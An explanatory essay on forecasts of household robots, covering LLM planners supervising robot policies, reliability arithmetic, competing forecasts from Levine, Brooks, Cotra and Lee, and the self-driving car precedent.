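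Berman and colleagues had MolmoAct supervised by a language model, which could accept, adjust or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. On familiar tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, was a worse supervisor than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. The experiment shows that a better language model doesn't automatically make a better combined system. It doesn't refute Gervet, though, whose planner would choose skills and leave the individual movements alone.

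Language models also can't yet plan reliably in physical space, so robot companies can't just buy that ability. In Butter-Bench, language models directed a robot vacuum that could already drive to a location and take pictures. Jacobs reports in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people completed 95%. Newer models would probably do better.

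Some researchers expect the division to disappear. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over everything, because it is slow to react to sudden changes. Even if large models become fast enough, robots may still need a small local model in case the internet connection fails.

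As long as planning and movement are handled separately, the robot's movement skills limit how much a better planner can help. Suppose a job has ten steps and the robot performs each one successfully 90% of the time, with no retries. If the planner produces a workable plan 70% of the time, the robot completes about 24% of jobs. Raising the planner's success rate to 95% increases that to 33%, and a perfect planner would increase it to only 35%. Keeping the original planner but raising the success rate per step to 99% would increase it to 63%.

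## What do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

Forecasts for a robot that can run a household range from about 2030 to well beyond 2036. Forecasters disagree about how easily robots will pick up new tasks, where the data will come from, whether robots need a sense of touch and how reliable they must be. Some older forecasts can now be checked. Holson was too pessimistic about when robots would first do his household tasks, while car companies were far too optimistic about when driverless cars would be in wide use.

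### Who expects what, and by when

On 12 September 2025, Patel asked Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence when a robot would run a house as well as a human housekeeper (*Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Patel 2025). Levine said that less than ten years was reasonable "if we're a bit lucky", and agreed to a median of five years only after Patel pressed him for a number. A median should already allow for bad luck, so his estimate may be somewhat optimistic.

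Rodney Brooks has published dated forecasts since 2018 and scores them every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he expects the dexterity of deployable robots to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) lists his older forecasts for home robots.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes for Understanding AI, debate when AI systems could reach a much more demanding milestone, the ability to run the mines, power plants and factories they depend on if every human died.

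| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Levine, September 2025 | A robot runs a house as well as a human housekeeper | Median of five years, or 2030 |
| Brooks, January 2018 | A robot that can get around almost any US home goes on sale | Not before 2030, or 2035 for an affordable one |
| Brooks, March 2025 | Deployable robots approach the dexterity of human hands | Not until after 2036 |
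| Cotra | AI systems can maintain and expand themselves without human labour | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Lee | The same | Less than 10% within 20 years, median 50 years |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots, so a robot could run a house in 2030 while the economy still needed human workers for decades. Levine's and Brooks's forecasts conflict more directly, unless a robot can keep house with hands much worse than a person's.

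### The case for fast progress

Levine thinks the important date is the start of what he calls a flywheel. Once a robot is good enough to do useful work, the experience it collects on the job makes it better, so it is given more work. He compares this with coding assistants, which began by completing single functions and now write much larger pieces of software. A robot might likewise start by making coffee and later run the coffee shop.

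Robots can start this process earlier if they need less training for each task, as Generalist and Skild AI claim theirs now do. While developing π0.5, Levine's team found that robots can also learn from spoken instructions. Telling a robot which object to pick up next gave it useful training data without anyone steering its arms. Robots also sometimes combine skills in ways nobody planned. One laundry robot accidentally took two T-shirts from a bin and put the second one back when it got in the way. It did the same whenever the researchers repeated the situation.

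Cheaper hardware allows companies to collect more data. In 2014 Levine used a research robot that cost $400,000. The arms he later bought for his laboratory cost $30,000 each, and the ones Physical Intelligence uses cost about $3,000. Levine attributes the drop in price partly to larger production runs and partly to AI, since a policy can use images from a cheap camera to correct for an arm's imprecise movements.

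Cotra also expects AI in general to become much better at learning from a few examples. She suspects software is the main reason humanoids are not very useful now. If so, a better model could quickly make many existing robots more useful. Coding agents that train robot policies, as in Nvidia's ENPIRE, could lead to such a model sooner.

Patel objected that chatbots are already in wide use and haven't taught themselves every office job. Levine replied that their developers do learn from that use, though not automatically, and that physical mistakes are easier to notice. Anyone can see that a shirt is badly folded, but a person may never find out that a chatbot's answer was wrong. Levine's point is fair for obvious mistakes, but a robot may not detect subtler ones, such as leaving a freezer door slightly open.

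Levine also hoped that within one or two years a robot would be in use doing work people wanted done. On a modest reading, that has happened. Physical Intelligence had robots at customers' sites by February 2026. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% passing the quality check. But folding towels is a small start, and it isn't clear how much it helps a robot with other chores.

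### Robots that build robots

Growth could become much faster if robots could build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, estimates that the number of robots might then double in about a year at first. The most recent doubling took six years.

One of Forethought's two estimates starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital. If all that output went into new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Forethought assumes that very capable AI managers could shorten this to a year or less.

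The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive per hour as an average worker would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this to between one and two years because somebody must also build the factories, then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace the people who plan the work.

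Both estimates assume that robots can already do every physical task as well as a person. The second would be very different for today's robots. One that worked around the clock at a fifth of human speed would produce about $24,000 of work a year and take more than four years to pay for itself, even if it never failed or broke down. Forethought's argument therefore concerns how fast robots could multiply once they are capable, and gives little reason to expect capable robots soon. Forethought predicts that AI will automate mental work first, because physical tasks are more varied and data about them costs more to collect.

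### The case for slow progress

Brooks's main objection is that nobody has a good way to record and transmit touch, so videos of people's hands leave out much of what makes those hands skilful. Neural networks learned to handle speech, images and text very well, but engineers already had good ways to record and transmit all three. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs.

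He illustrates this with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she drops matches and takes about four times as long.

Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. His rule is that a technology usually takes at least a decade to get from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot, because engineers have to find out how it fails when nobody is there to help. He thinks no laboratory has yet demonstrated real dexterity, so that decade hasn't begun.

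The evidence since then has weakened the argument about touch. Physical Intelligence's robots used a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors, and Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. The woman in the match videos was slow with numb fingertips but did light the match, and Physical Intelligence's robots were slow too. A poor sense of touch may therefore make many jobs slow without making them impossible, which is a milder conclusion than Brooks's. The comparison between the woman and the robots isn't exact, since she could still feel forces through the rest of her hand and her muscles.

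Understanding AI's September 2026 essay makes a case for slow progress that doesn't depend on touch. It expects the remaining problems to take many years, perhaps decades:

- **Transfer.** Where a company could afford to put great effort into automating one task, conventional machines mostly do it already. The remaining jobs vary too much for a robot that needs lengthy training on each.
- **Long tasks.** Fitting kitchen cabinets takes hours, but Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember at most 15 minutes of its own work. Robot sensors can produce a terabyte of data a day, so developers have to compress it heavily.
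- **Safety.** Most humanoids on legs must constantly adjust their balance and will fall if the motors stop. 1X makes its home robot light and soft for this reason, but still excludes families with young children from its first tests. Wheels would prevent most such falls, but a wheeled robot can't climb stairs.
- **Cost and maintenance.** The purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying a robot. If it is 40%, a tenfold fall in the price lowers the total by only 36%.

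Lee adds that a humanoid that has to go back to the factory every week can't compete with a simpler machine. For many jobs, he expects companies to bolt a cheap robot to the floor and pay a person to bring it the parts.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Ten years ago, many people wrongly expected driverless cars to be everywhere by now. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car with no steering wheel by 2021, but it didn't. John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, was also wrong in predicting that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years and that by 2025 owning a car would "go the way of the DVD".

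In early September 2026, Waymo had robotaxis in 11 cities, though Brooks writes that it stopped driving on freeways that May after several safety incidents. Amazon's Zoox runs a much smaller service. General Motors closed its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024. Cruise had suspended service about a year earlier, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit.

Robotaxis also still need people. Waymo's remote staff can guide a car when its software can't work out what to do, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they often sent the remote staff a confirmation request first. The staff couldn't keep up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. A company with thousands of home robots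 could have the same problem if a faulty update left them all needing help at once.

Levine has good reasons to expect robots to spread faster than driverless cars. When Google began its driverless car project in 2009, computer vision was poor, whereas robots today can use models that already contain a good deal of knowledge about the world. Robots can also start with easier work, such as washing dishes. A broken plate matters much less than a car crash, and the robot can often correct its mistake and learn from it.

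But Lee's example of sidewalk delivery robots shows that harmless machines can spread slowly too. About six years before the interview, he saw Starship's robots carry lunches around a university at four miles an hour and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins slowed their spread. Homes are also less orderly than roads, and a housekeeper has far more to learn than a driver. The precedent is therefore little help in predicting when the first useful home robots will arrive, but it is a good reason to expect many years between their arrival and widespread use.

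### How earlier robot forecasts turned out

Brooks predicted in 2018 that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot carrying a package from a vehicle into a house before 2025. He was right, and in mid-2026 he wrote that there had still been no plausible demonstration. He also predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He already counts that prediction as correct because he knows of no robot that can reliably do even one of these tasks.

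These successes are less impressive than they look, because a forecast that something won't happen before 2028 comes true if it happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Brooks made fewer of the riskier forecasts that something will happen by a given date. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available by 2040, and that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031. He now considers the second forecast "in grave danger".

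Brooks also scores his own forecasts. He predicted that no driverless taxi would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032, and he still counts that forecast as open. Someone who thinks Waymo already offers this would call the forecast wrong, but someone who thinks Waymo's use of remote staff disqualifies it would not.

Holson, by contrast, was too pessimistic about his first 15 tasks. A demonstration needs only one success by one robot, while widespread use needs reliability, repairs, factories and willing customers. Experts can therefore be too pessimistic about demonstrations and still be too optimistic about widespread use, so their pessimism about the first is only weak evidence that they are too pessimistic about the second.

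### Why some experts won't name a year

Understanding Robots says that without independent tests of the leading models, "we're sort of flying blind". In Figure's trial in 30 homes, the robots failed at about 44% of chores. If a useful home robot can fail at only 1%, the failure rate would have to halve about five and a half times. Nobody has measured how long each halving takes. If it takes six months, robots would reach 1% in mid-2029, early enough to fit Levine's forecast. If it takes two years, they would reach it in 2037, which would fit Brooks's.

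Real workplaces also have surprises that tests miss. Fetch Robotics once simulated a warehouse assuming that workers would always walk to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and the system performed very differently than it had in the simulation.

The pace is uncertain, but some dates are still more plausible than others. A robot that reliably runs most homes by the end of 2027 would require a far larger jump in capability than any trial so far supports.

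### What would change each side's mind

The disagreement over transfer is the easiest to test. Rivière and Denain note that no one has yet shown that robots can handle unfamiliar appliance controls, a nearly full dishwasher or dried-on food. Outsiders could choose homes and chores after a company has frozen its model, then give the robot one demonstration of each chore. Success rates above 90% would undermine much of the case for slow progress. If robots still failed half the time in 2028, Levine's date of 2030 would look very unlikely.

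Levine says nobody knows whether robots will need as much data as language models did. He cares more about having enough to start the flywheel. A company could show whether the flywheel works by publishing how often people have to help its robots at each new site. If robots that learned from the first hundred hotels needed much less help on their first day in the next one, deployment would be teaching them general skills. If they improved only in hotels where they already worked, Goldberg's data gap would remain a serious obstacle.

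Researchers could test whether robots need touch by training the same policy with and without touch sensors, using the same number of demonstrations. If the version with sensors did much better, that would support Brooks. He would have to reconsider if a robot with only cameras could take matches from a box and light them at close to human speed, and do equally well at other fiddly jobs it hadn't practised.

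How reliable a robot must be depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose a humanoid falls once in 1,000 hours and works four hours a day. Its owner sees a fall about every eight months, but a company with 10,000 such robots has 40 falls a day, some of them near children. We would therefore learn more from records of falls and repairs in the first home deployments than from another set of success rates.

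Cotra and Lee have both said what evidence would change their forecasts. Cotra would expect robots to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. Lee would expect them sooner if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids grew quickly, even if their hands stayed clumsy, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.
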